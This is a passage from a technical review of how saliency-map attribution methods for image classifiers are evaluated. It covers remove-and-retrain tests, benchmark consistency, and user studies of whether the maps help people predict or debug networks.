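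More elaborate methods did not always do better. SHAP-IQ, which extends SHAP to interactions between features, missed needed inputs in 52 percent of ANDOR cases, compared with 45 percent for KernelSHAP. This comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers reduced SHAP-IQ's scores for pairs of inputs to one score per input by taking the largest. Although Guided Grad-CAM had failed the randomization tests, it missed needed inputs in 28 percent of cases, much less often than Grad-CAM.

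Rao and colleagues tested their own simple extension, which blurs a finished map. On the grid with its connections intact, where the correct attribution is less certain than on the disconnected grid, blurred Integrated Gradients beat Grad-CAM on VGG11, an older image network. On the disconnected grid, blurring made the results slightly worse because it spread attribution into cells that could not affect the output. Blurring gradient times input also helped on VGG11, but not on ResNet-18 or on a version of VGG11 with batch normalisation, a common type of layer that recentres the signals inside a network.

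## Whether extensions score better than the methods they extend

Most papers that propose an extension test it on ordinary trained networks, where nobody knows the correct attribution. They usually rely on a removal test, which deletes the features that a method scored highest and measures how far the model's output falls. If $S_k$ is the set of the $k$ highest-scored features, and $x_{\setminus S_k}$ is the input without them, the test records

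$$f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S_k})$$

for larger and larger $k$. The faster the output falls, the better the method does. This version is often called deletion. Researchers also delete the lowest-scored features first, in which case the output should hold up, or start from a blank image and insert the highest-scored features, in which case it should rise quickly.

Deleting a pixel means painting over it, for instance in grey. The output of a network trained on intact photographs may then fall because the picture looks unfamiliar, not because the deleted pixels mattered. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect on ResNet-50, an image classifier that was right on 76.68 percent of ImageNet pictures. Replacing a random 90 percent of the pixels in each picture cut its accuracy to 0.5 percent, but a new network trained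 on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53 percent. Most of the fall therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the pictures rather than from lost information.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed a removal test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image with a trained network.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scored 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the pixels with the average colour.
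3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

The researchers repeated the training five times for each method and level of removal. The parent methods were the gradient, guided backpropagation, and Integrated Gradients with a black reference. They tested each parent alone and in three extended versions that use 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad averages the scores over the copies, SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. They also tested each parent with its scores squared but not averaged. The paper reports 18 estimators in total, although the groups it lists add up to 15. The controls were a random ranking and an edge detector.

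The datasets were ImageNet, Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of bird species). The table shows accuracy on the two smaller datasets, in percent, after 90 percent of the pixels were removed; lower is better.

| Dataset and parent method | Parent alone | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birdsnap, gradient | 56.1 | 65.0 | 12.4 | 9.2 |
| Birdsnap, Integrated Gradients | 60.3 | 64.5 | 14.9 | 16.4 |
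| Birdsnap, guided backpropagation | 59.8 | 47.7 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Food-101, gradient | 78.4 | 83.1 | 8.3 | 15.7 |
| Food-101, Integrated Gradients | 80.9 | 82.9 | 27.8 | 25.2 |
| Food-101, guided backpropagation | 75.7 | 69.2 | 25.0 | 23.9 |

The random ranking gave 38.1 percent on Birdsnap and 68.4 percent on Food-101, and the edge detector gave 44.3 and 69.6 percent. All three parent methods did worse than both controls on both datasets. On ImageNet, the gradient (66.8 percent) also did worse than the random ranking (63.5 percent). The paper describes the parent methods as worse than random at every level of removal, but in its own figures guided backpropagation did slightly better than random on all three datasets when 10 percent of the pixels were removed.

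SmoothGrad made the gradient and Integrated Gradients score worse while taking 15 times the computation, but it improved guided backpropagation. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad scored far better than everything else. Applied to the gradient on ImageNet, they lowered accuracy to 11.1 and 10.4 percent respectively, where lower is better.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports a later test of the same kind on CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small pictures. With Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and DeepSHAP, accuracy did not drop until about 70 percent of the pixels were removed. This supports the poor result for two of the original methods, but the study did not include SmoothGrad or its variants.

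### Why squaring changes the ranking

SmoothGrad-Squared and SmoothGrad differ by a single operation. If $g$ is the gradient at one pixel on a noisy copy of the image, then over all the copies

$$\text{mean}(g^2) = \text{mean}(g)^2 + \text{variance}(g)$$

SmoothGrad returns $\text{mean}(g)$, VarGrad returns the variance, and SmoothGrad-Squared returns the sum on the right. Take three pixels and four noisy copies:

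| Pixel | Gradients on the four copies | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, −3, 3, −3 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | −2, −2, −2, −2 | −2 | 4 | 0 |

SmoothGrad ranks B first because the large gradients at A cancel out, while the other two methods rank A first. Hooker and colleagues found that for many images the mean gradient was much smaller than the mean squared gradient. Most pixels therefore resembled A, and those other two methods gave similar maps.

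SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad are not interchangeable in general. In a linear model, the gradient for feature $i$ is its weight $w_i$ on every noisy copy of the input. SmoothGrad-Squared therefore gives the feature a score of $w_i^2$, while VarGrad gives every feature zero, however large its weight. VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies across the copies, not how much the output depends on the feature. Its good results suggest that in these image networks the gradient varies most at pixels that carry a lot of information.

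Squaring the parent methods' scores without averaging made the scores slightly better than a random ranking. For guided backpropagation, it improved the result by 8.4 points with 90 percent of the pixels removed. Averaging without squaring made two of the three parent methods worse. The large gains appeared only when Hooker and colleagues squared the scores and then averaged them, and they say they do not fully understand why.

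Part of the answer is how the test treats negative scores. It removes pixels in order from the most positive score to the most negative, so under SmoothGrad's ranking it would remove pixel C last, even though the output depends more on C than on B. Removing 90 percent of the pixels leaves the 10 percent with the most negative scores, which may be as informative as the pixels with the most positive scores. This would explain why signed rankings can do worse than random ones. Squaring has the same effect on a ranking as taking absolute values, so it removes this problem.

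The study's reverse test supports this explanation. Hooker and colleagues kept the highest-scored pixels, removed the rest and retrained the model, so higher accuracy is better here. The table shows the accuracy with 10 percent of the pixels kept.

| Ranking | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.2 | 68.1 |
| Gradient | 57.5 | 78.8 |
| SmoothGrad | 64.6 | 83.3 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 55.3 | 73.1 |
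| VarGrad | 55.0 | 74.2 |

SmoothGrad now scores better than the method it extends and both squared variants, and every method in the table scores better than the random ranking. On Birdsnap, a network could reach 66.7 percent accuracy on intact pictures, 64.6 percent using only the tenth of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest, and 65.0 percent using only the tenth it ranked lowest. Either tenth was therefore almost enough on its own. With SmoothGrad-Squared, the lowest-ranked tenth gave only 12.4 percent.

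Hooker and colleagues set the reverse test aside because it separated the methods poorly. It does when most of the pixels remain, but the differences are large when only 10 percent are kept. The study is good evidence against deleting pixels in the order of SmoothGrad's signed scores, but much weaker evidence that averaging makes the gradient less faithful. A direct comparison would require squaring the SmoothGrad map after averaging, which removes the sign but leaves the cancellation in place. The paper reports results only for squaring before averaging.

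### Objections to retraining

Retraining solves the problem of unfamiliar pictures, but the test then measures the accuracy of a different network. Srinivas and Fleuret, who used ROAR to support their own method, point out that the new network may rely on parts of the input that the original did not use.

Suppose two pixels always have the same value, that value determines the label, and the original network uses only the first pixel. A faithful attribution gives the second pixel zero. If we remove the first pixel and retrain, the new network predicts the label from the second and its accuracy does not fall. If we instead follow a method that wrongly credits both pixels, we remove both and accuracy collapses, which gives the unfaithful method the better score.

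Hooker and colleagues argue that this kind of redundancy would show up as a sudden drop in accuracy at some level of removal. They also argue that when accuracy falls, the removed features were very likely informative to the original model. This is plausible for most large drops, but it does not follow from the test, which shows only that the remaining pixels are less useful to a new network.

Their own demonstration on artificial data illustrates the difference. Each example has 16 features,

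$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}$$

and the label is 1 when $z$ is positive. Only the first four entries of $a$ are non-zero, so only four features contain $z$. The disturbance $\eta$ affects all 16. The researchers fitted a linear model and then removed the 12 features without $z$ first, which they treat as the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it did not fall until those 12 features, or 75 percent of the total, were gone. They conclude that only the retrained test correctly exposed the bad ranking.

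But a linear model fitted to these data will generally use the 12 features. They contain the same disturbance as the other four, so the model can subtract it, as the hospital model subtracted the weight of the blanket. If the 12 features are deleted, accuracy falls because the model was using them to remove the disturbance. A retrained model can cancel the disturbance with the four remaining features instead. Retraining therefore correctly identified the features that carry information about the label, but it did not show which features the original model had used.

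The pattern of the deleted pixels can also reveal the class. Suppose a method always highlights the top left corner for cats and the bottom right corner for dogs. After removal, every cat picture has a grey patch in the top left and every dog picture has one in the bottom right. A retrained network can classify them perfectly from the position of the patch, even if no part of the animal remains. The method then gets a bad score, although it may have found every pixel that mattered. This could partly explain why networks did so well on either end of SmoothGrad's ranking.

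Smooth maps have another advantage on ROAR. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are similar, so a retrained network can fill in scattered gaps but not a missing region. Zhang and colleagues saw this effect when they tested InputIBA, their extension of IBA. IBA adds noise inside the network and looks for the parts that must stay free of noise to preserve the prediction. InputIBA does this for the pixels themselves and returns a more detailed map. It beat IBA and all the other methods they tried on deletion and insertion for ImageNet, but on ROAR it did slightly worse than Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth blobs. When they blurred the InputIBA maps, its ROAR results became similar to Grad-CAM's.

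Blurring a finished map adds no information about the network, so a gain from blurring cannot come from showing more accurately what the network used. The same effect may have helped SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues observed that these tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread more widely over the image. On Birdsnap, the best scores came from combining the two methods with guided backpropagation, which barely depends on the last layers of the network. A high score may therefore require only an outline of the bird, filled in by averaging.

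### Tests designed to repair these faults

In 2022, Rong and colleagues introduced ROAD ("remove and debias") to prevent the pattern of deleted pixels from leaking information. ROAD fills each gap with a mixture of the surrounding pixels plus a little noise, which makes it harder to see where pixels were removed, and it avoids retraining. According to *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024), Rong and colleagues developed ROAD after noticing that ROAR ranked methods differently depending on whether the highest-scored or lowest-scored pixels were removed first. They attributed this inconsistency to the leak, and ROAD gave consistent rankings in their experiments.

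Duan and colleagues tested ROAD on two combinations of network and dataset, each with both orders of removal. They compared the rankings of eight saliency methods across these four cases, and no two rankings had a correlation above 0.8. They also object that a filled-in pixel still has a definite value, which may affect the prediction. Four cases are not many, but the result is a reason not to treat ROAD as a settled standard.

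Their own proposal, Meta-Rank, uses ordinary deletion without retraining and combines the results from many settings. They ran the eight methods on 26 cases, drawn from six convolutional networks, four image datasets and both orders of removal. The rankings often changed between cases:

| What changed between two cases | Comparisons with a rank correlation above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| The network | 2 of 18 |
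| The dataset | 5 of 18 |
| The order of removal | 0 of 9 |

Guided backpropagation was among the best methods for VGG-19 on ImageNet but third from last for VGG-19 on Food-101. LRP came last for Inception v4 on ImageNet but did much better on the other two networks. By contrast, the rankings hardly changed between stages of training the same network.

With only eight methods, a correlation threshold of 0.8 is strict. If one method moves from first place to fifth and the others keep their order, the correlation falls to 0.76. The table therefore does not show that the rankings were unrelated. But a change of that size could easily reverse a comparison between an extension and its parent, which is usually the result a paper reports from one or two networks.

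Meta-Rank summarises all the cases in one score $\kappa$ per method. The difference between two scores is meant to match the log odds that one method beats the other:

$$\kappa_p - \kappa_q = \log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

where $P$ is the share of cases in which method $p$ ranks above method $q$. Gradient times input came first with 2.32, followed by Integrated Gradients with 2.07 and DeepLIFT with 1.08. The plain gradient scored −0.05. These scores imply that Integrated Gradients beats the gradient in about 89 percent of cases but loses to gradient times input in about 56 percent. Integrated Gradients needs many passes through the network and gradient times input needs only one, so on this test the extra work brought no benefit over the simpler method. Guided Grad-CAM ranked below guided backpropagation, one of the two methods it combines.

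Integrated Gradients scored better than the gradient in Meta-Rank, but in ROAR the gradient did better on all three datasets when 90 percent of the pixels were removed. The two studies differ in whether they retrained, and also in their networks and datasets, so it isn't clear which difference reversed the result. Someone could support or dispute the claim that Integrated Gradients improves on the gradient by choosing which study to cite.

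Combining many cases makes a ranking less dependent on any one of them. Duan and colleagues believe it also helps cancel out the errors that come from deleting pixels, but this applies only to errors that vary from case to case. Every case in the benchmark deletes pixels from images given to a network that has not been trained to handle missing pixels, so any advantage this gives to one kind of map will remain after averaging.

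### Whether the tests agree with each other

Stassin, Englebert and colleagues compared the measures instead of the methods in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*. They applied 14 measures to nine saliency methods and three dummy maps that ignore the network: random scores, an edge detector, and a blob in the centre of the picture. They used 2,000 pictures from ImageNet with two networks and 2,000 from CIFAR-10 with one. Six of the measures are supposed to capture faithfulness, and all six are computed by deleting or adding features and recording the network's output.

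No two of these six measures agreed significantly on all the networks and datasets. Pixel Flipping and Selectivity, for instance, both delete the highest-scored parts of the image first, and differ mainly in that Pixel Flipping deletes pixels while Selectivity deletes patches. With black as the replacement colour, their rankings of the methods had a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.79 on CIFAR-10, but the study reports no significant agreement between them on ImageNet.

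The replacement colour also mattered. Stassin and colleagues repeated the tests on ResNet-50 with black, white and two kinds of random values. Selectivity gave similar rankings each time, with correlations above 0.85. For Pixel Flipping, some correlations were below 0.2, which means that only about 60 percent of method pairs were in the same order under both replacement values. Papers that delete single pixels and report one replacement value could therefore reach a different conclusion with another value.

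A useful measure of faithfulness should at least rank the dummy maps last, but none of the six measures did so consistently. Pixel Flipping and Selectivity both ranked the random map well on ResNet-50, and another measure ranked the central blob first or last depending on the dataset. The random map's good rank fits the 0.5 percent accuracy that Hooker and colleagues measured. Removing scattered pixels disrupts a network that has not been retrained, so a method can lower the output quickly by choosing scattered pixels, whether or not they matter.

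Stassin and colleagues warn that gradient-based methods, which produce scattered maps, will usually score best on tests without retraining, so they recommend comparing only methods with similar-looking maps. With retraining, smooth maps have the advantage. An extension that makes a map smoother could therefore score worse on one test and better on the other without becoming more or less faithful. The pattern doesn't always hold, since Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP did badly on ImageNet even without retraining in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

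### New paths and references for Integrated Gradients

Many extensions of Integrated Gradients change the reference input or the path that leads from it to the image. If the path is $\gamma$, with $\gamma(0) = x'$ and $\gamma(1) = x$, the score of feature $i$ is

$$a_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\, \frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

Integrated gradients follows a straight line from a black image $x'$ to the input $x$. The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$ along any path, so this property, called completeness, cannot show which path is best. Developers of extensions need another reason to prefer their own path, and they often use a removal test.

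One family of extensions replaces the black image with an adversarial example, an image that the network classifies differently from the original although a person would hardly notice the change. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration*, argue that this makes the reference less arbitrary. A black image may not be a sensible starting point for a given network, but an adversarial example changes the network's decision by definition, so the features that separate it from the original must have been important to that decision.

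To find one, an attack starts from the image and repeatedly moves each pixel by a small step in the direction that increases the network's error:

$$x^{t+1} = x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla L(x^t)\big)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, which is high when the network gives the true label a low probability, and $\alpha$ is the step size. After each step, the attack also keeps the image from moving too far from the original. Methods of this kind, such as Adversarial Gradient Integration and AttEXplore, add up gradients along the attack's path, which usually bends.

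Zhu and colleagues extended AttEXplore with ten newer kinds of attack, chosen because their adversarial examples tend to fool other networks too. They call the best-performing version AttEXplore++. They report that insertion and deletion scores improved by an average of 7.57 percent over AttEXplore and 32.62 percent over other methods, in tests on ImageNet with three convolutional networks and two vision transformers.

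These gains are hard to interpret. Insertion and deletion use a network that has not been retrained, so they have the weaknesses described above. Picking the best of many variants by a score also tends to exaggerate its advantage on that score, unless the final comparison uses new images. The new reference also changes what the method measures. For the gazelle photograph, a method with a black reference measures what the photograph's contents add to the gazelle score, while one with an adversarial reference identifies tiny changes that would make the network predict something else. The results could be quite different, and a removal test that blacks out many pixels does not directly measure either effect.

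There is little independent evidence that these extensions score better than the methods they extend. ROAR, Meta-Rank and the comparison by Stassin and colleagues all included the original Integrated Gradients but none of its versions with a bent path or an adversarial reference. Independent simulations by Koenen and Wright provide somewhat more support for Expected Gradients, but they measured contributions relative to the average, the quantity Expected Gradients is designed to estimate.

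Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, propose both an extension of Integrated Gradients and the measure used to evaluate it. They apply Integrated Gradients to the features in a middle layer of the network, and use the values that layer produces for a chosen input, usually a black image, as the reference. They reject removal tests because features work together, and when two features are both necessary, removing either one destroys the whole output. This is a fair criticism of tests that remove one feature at a time.

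Their alternative is the attribution error, the gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output that the scores are meant to explain:

$$\Big|\sum_i a_i - \big(f(x) - f(x')\big)\Big|$$

The new method was compared with ODAM, a gradient-based method for networks that locate objects in pictures, on 1,194 photographs. For the probability of the object's class, ODAM had an average error of 0.98. The new method had an error of 0.27 when applied to an earlier layer and 0.03 when applied to a later one. It took 169 minutes on the earlier layer and 36 minutes on the later one, compared with 3 minutes for ODAM. In a second comparison, on an image classifier, the new method also had a much smaller error than Layer-CAM.

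The result was almost guaranteed because Integrated Gradients is complete, so its only attribution error comes from approximating the integral in a limited number of steps. In the first comparison, Cui and Fan reran the calculation with 2,000 steps instead of 256 for any photograph whose relative error was above 0.5. ODAM was not designed to divide up the difference from a black image, and they acknowledge that comparing the two methods is not strictly appropriate because their references differ. They did not compare their version with the original Integrated Gradients, which would also approach zero error with enough steps.

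The attribution error is worth checking because a large one means that the calculation used too few steps. But a low error doesn't mean that the method credited the right features. A method that assigned the entire difference $f(x) - f(x')$ to the top-left pixel, and zero to all the others, would have an attribution error of zero on every image.

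## Whether better-scoring explanations help people

Removal tests and ground-truth tests compare an attribution with a model and don't require anyone to read the attribution, so an extension can score higher without helping anyone understand the model. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, give the extreme example of a list of all of a network's parameters, which would be a completely faithful explanation that nobody could learn anything from. A simplified explanation may be easy to follow but still mislead.

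The usual measure of whether an explanation works for people is simulatability, which is how well a person who has seen explanations can predict the model's output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In forward simulation, people see an input and its explanation and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, its output and the explanation, and predict the model's output for a changed input.

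In forward simulation, a map can reveal the network's answer without explaining it. If a method added a red dot to the corner of the map whenever the network answered "wolf", people could predict every answer without learning anything about the network. Colin and colleagues avoided this by showing people maps only during training, then asking them to predict the network's output on new images without maps.

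### Three prediction tasks

They gathered data from 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and analysed about 240 people per task after screening. There were three tasks, each with two classes:

- Husky vs. Wolf used a network that relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal.
- Leaves used a network that separates two plant families whose leaves non-experts cannot tell apart by shape.
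- ImageNet used a standard network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

In the first and third tasks, half the network's answers were wrong, so people could not succeed just by recognising the animal.

The study split participants into eight groups of about 30. Six groups saw maps from different saliency methods, and one saw no maps. The last saw a control map that highlights whatever stands out visually and doesn't depend on the network, in case any heatmap makes people pay more attention. An earlier study had tested each person first without explanations and then with them, so practice could have produced some of the gain. Comparing separate groups rules out this practice effect.

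People studied five images with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones, and did this three times. The utility score compares their accuracy with that of the group without maps:

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the class the network predicts for a new image $x$. A person who trained on $K$ images with maps guesses $\psi^{(K)}(x)$, and a person who trained on the same images without maps guesses $\psi^{(0)}(x)$. The overall score is the area under the curve across the three rounds, which here roughly equals the ratio of the average accuracies. On Husky vs. Wolf, people averaged 61.6 percent without maps and 74.0 percent with SmoothGrad, which gives SmoothGrad a utility of 1.20.

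| Map | Husky vs. Wolf | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Utility scores from different tasks are not directly comparable. People without maps got 75 percent right on Leaves, so the highest possible utility there was 1.33, compared with 1.62 on Husky vs. Wolf. SmoothGrad scored lower on Leaves (1.13) than on Husky vs. Wolf (1.20), but it closed more of the gap to perfect prediction, about 40 percent compared with 32 percent.

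On Husky vs. Wolf, Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no maps. On Leaves, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were significantly better. No method helped on ImageNet. Colin and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most useful method, presumably because it was the only one to do significantly better than no maps on two tasks, although Grad-CAM had a higher average over those two tasks.

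The reported significance tests compare methods only with the group without maps, so they do not show that SmoothGrad helps more than the gradient. On Husky vs. Wolf, people with SmoothGrad were 8.4 points more accurate than people with the gradient. That difference is probably not significant with groups of this size, since the 9.5-point advantage of Integrated Gradients over no maps was not significant. On Leaves, SmoothGrad and the gradient tied.

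### Faithfulness scores and usefulness

Colin and colleagues then checked whether methods with better deletion scores were more useful to people. The relationship was weak and, if anything, negative. They find this alarming because researchers use such scores to decide which methods are better. But six methods per task are too few to show that more faithful maps are less useful. The comparisons between removal tests also showed that deletion is a doubtful measure of faithfulness, so the weak relationship may be due to the measure.

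They also considered whether the maps were too complex, using compressed file size as a rough measure. Simpler maps were more useful on Husky vs. Wolf, but complexity did not explain why every method failed on ImageNet.

The visual similarity between the highlighted parts of the two classes was a better predictor, and the maps became less useful as it increased. If a map highlights the ears of both foxes, people know where to look but not which ear shape means "red fox". On ImageNet, the highlighted parts looked very similar for every method. This evidence comes from only three tasks, which also differ in other ways, but the explanation fits the earlier electrocardiogram example.

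### SmoothGrad's conflicting results

When Hooker and colleagues removed pixels and retrained the network, SmoothGrad did worse than both the gradient and a random ranking. In the experiment with people, SmoothGrad did better than the gradient on one task and equally well on another.

These results are compatible because the two tests use the map differently. The removal test depends on the exact order of the pixels, while a person looks at the whole picture and only has to notice that the bright area is on the snow. If the important pixels are scattered among other bright specks, the person may see only noise. Averaging can turn them into a visible patch even if it doesn't improve the order of the individual pixels.

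For the same reason, SmoothGrad's usefulness does not show that it is more faithful. Any map that highlights the background would teach people the right rule on Husky vs. Wolf, even if it highlighted the background for every network. The control map does not rule this out, because it highlights whatever stands out visually, which may well be the animal. A stricter experiment would add a second network that relies on the animals and check whether people learn this from its maps. It could also include a blurred gradient map, to test whether averaging over noisy copies does anything that ordinary blurring does not.

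### Trust, understanding and automatic scores

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared LIME, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation using questionnaires, prediction tasks and automatic scores. The analysis covered 166 graduates in information or communication technology, each of whom saw maps from only one method. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, they saw three photographs with maps, then estimated how often the network classified that class correctly and guessed which of six more photographs it would get right.

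| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy (points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong guesses about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Share of attribution inside the object's box (higher is better) | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

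The three groups did not differ significantly in trust or satisfaction. Grad-CAM led to significantly better accuracy estimates than the other two methods, and to fewer wrong guesses than LIME. But guided backpropagation had the best result on four of the seven automatic scores.

The study had no group without maps, so it cannot show whether any method helped. Even with Grad-CAM, the error rate was not much below the 50 percent expected from a coin flip. The display may also have favoured Grad-CAM, because its maps lay over the clearly visible photograph, while guided backpropagation maps had no photograph behind them. Kares and colleagues placed the original photograph above each map to reduce this problem.

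They suggest that guided backpropagation may suit audits where faithfulness matters most, though they call the evidence inconclusive. Guided backpropagation failed the randomization tests, which is a strong reason not to follow this advice.

Kares and colleagues also tested whether the automatic scores predicted people's accuracy estimates within each group. Better deletion scores went with better estimates for guided backpropagation and LIME, but not significantly for Grad-CAM. For several other scores, worse values went with better estimates. For example, people estimated accuracy better with Grad-CAM and LIME maps that changed more when the researchers slightly altered the photograph. Each of these comparisons involves only 12 classes, and some classes may have been easier to judge, so the relationships may not hold elsewhere.

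Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay participants whether a network's label for a photograph was correct. They found that scores for how well a map locates the object correlate poorly with people's performance on this task. On ImageNet, including deliberately altered photographs, people were right 72.4 percent of the time when they saw only the network's confidence, 72.6 percent with Grad-CAM, and 72.1 percent with a heatmap from a program that finds the main object without using the classifier. Their accuracy was higher, at 76.1 percent, with three similar training photographs.

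On dog breeds, people were significantly less accurate with Extremal Perturbation (56.7 percent) than when they saw only the confidence (61.7 percent). Extremal Perturbation searches for the regions that best preserve the class score. The similar photographs also lowered accuracy on this task.

Judging whether a label is correct doesn't test simulatability, because someone who knows what a lorikeet looks like can reject a wrong label without understanding the network. The object-finding program is still a useful control because it shows that a heatmap can do as well as Grad-CAM on this task without depending on the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues also planned to test the gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, but dropped them after a pilot study because the maps were too noisy to be useful.

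### Finding faulty models

Developers often use saliency maps to look for faults, such as a network relying on the background. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested this use of the maps with 54 people, most of whom had experience with machine learning. The participants acted as quality testers at a company selling a dog-breed classifier. They saw photographs, predicted labels and saliency maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

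This experiment compares two extensions with their parent method, the gradient. The table shows the average ratings for a normal network and for one trained on photographs in which each breed had its own background.

| Map | Normal network | Network trained on linked backgrounds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 | 1.53 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 | 1.79 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 | −0.24 |

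A useful map should lead people to rate the normal network high and the faulty one low. Ratings with SmoothGrad did not differ significantly from ratings with the gradient for either network. Integrated Gradients, an extension that corrects the gradient's saturation problem, made people worse at telling the two networks apart in this task. They were significantly less willing to recommend the normal network than with the gradient, and significantly more willing to recommend the faulty one.

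Integrated Gradients did better on the automatic test, however. On a different network that relied on the background, the researchers measured how closely each map matched a mask covering only the background. Integrated Gradients scored 0.70, SmoothGrad 0.63, and the gradient 0.62. This is not a clean comparison because the networks differed, but it shows how a small gain on an automatic score could accompany a large loss for users.

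People also rejected networks with scrambled labels or a scrambled last layer, but mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong, so we can learn little about the maps from these results. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people might rely on the maps more in a field they know nothing about.

### Faults that nobody suspects

People find a fault more easily if they already suspect it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) therefore warned only some of their 200 participants that the network might rely on an irrelevant signal. Participants again rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5. One group saw SmoothGrad maps and another saw only the predictions. A third saw results from TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user defines with example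 images. A fourth saw the training images that most influenced a prediction.

| Shown to participants | Normal network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Judging by the median ratings, no group clearly rejected the faulty network without a warning, and only the TCAV group did with one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods are ineffective for unknown faults. That may be a little harsh on SmoothGrad, since its users' median rating was one point lower for the faulty network than for the normal one, a difference that did not appear when people saw only predictions. But a median of 3 means that a typical user was undecided about a network that should not have been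 sold.

The researchers also measured how often the maps produced false positives. They trained one network that associated a hospital tag on hand X-rays with a particular age group, and another that ignored the tag. They then compared each network's maps for tagged X-rays against a mask covering only the tag.

| Method | Network that relies on the tag | Network that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
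| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

A good method should score high in the first column and low in the second. Guided backpropagation matched the tag best whether or not the network used it. Integrated Gradients separated these two networks better than the gradient did, but it did slightly worse than the gradient on knee X-rays. All four methods scored 0.21 or less on a hand X-ray network that relied on a different irrelevant signal, a blurred background, so an engineer would be unlikely to find that fault from the maps.

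*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some methods may detect unknown faults. Its evidence comes from an automatic score, which may pick up differences between maps that a person would not notice.

### Limits of the user studies

Some participants were unlike the people who would use saliency maps at work. Colin and colleagues tested lay people for a few minutes each, and acknowledge that the best map for a novice may not be the best for an expert. Kares and colleagues recruited graduates, who were closer to likely users, but about half of them had no experience with saliency maps.

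Colin and colleagues used two-class tasks to keep the mental effort manageable for participants. They note that any problem with more classes can be turned into a choice between one class and all the others. However, someone who can predict when a network will answer "wolf" instead of "husky" may still be unable to predict which of 1,000 classes it will choose. People also get half the answers right by guessing, so an experiment needs many participants to detect a small difference between an extended method and the original.

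Some researchers replace the participants with a second model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a second model to predict the first one's outputs with the help of explanations. This is much cheaper than recruiting people, and the paper cites earlier work in which scores from such tests correlated with human judgments of usefulness. But a model can exploit patterns in the explanations that people cannot see, so explanations that improve its predictions may not help users.

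Most recent user studies have not compared an extended method with the method it extends. *ConEx* (2026) presents a method that explains images through concepts, and had 58 participants match a highlighted concept to example images. This tests whether people recognise the concept, but not whether they can predict the network's output. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) compared plain gradient maps from networks trained in three ways, and had 65 graduate students rate whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

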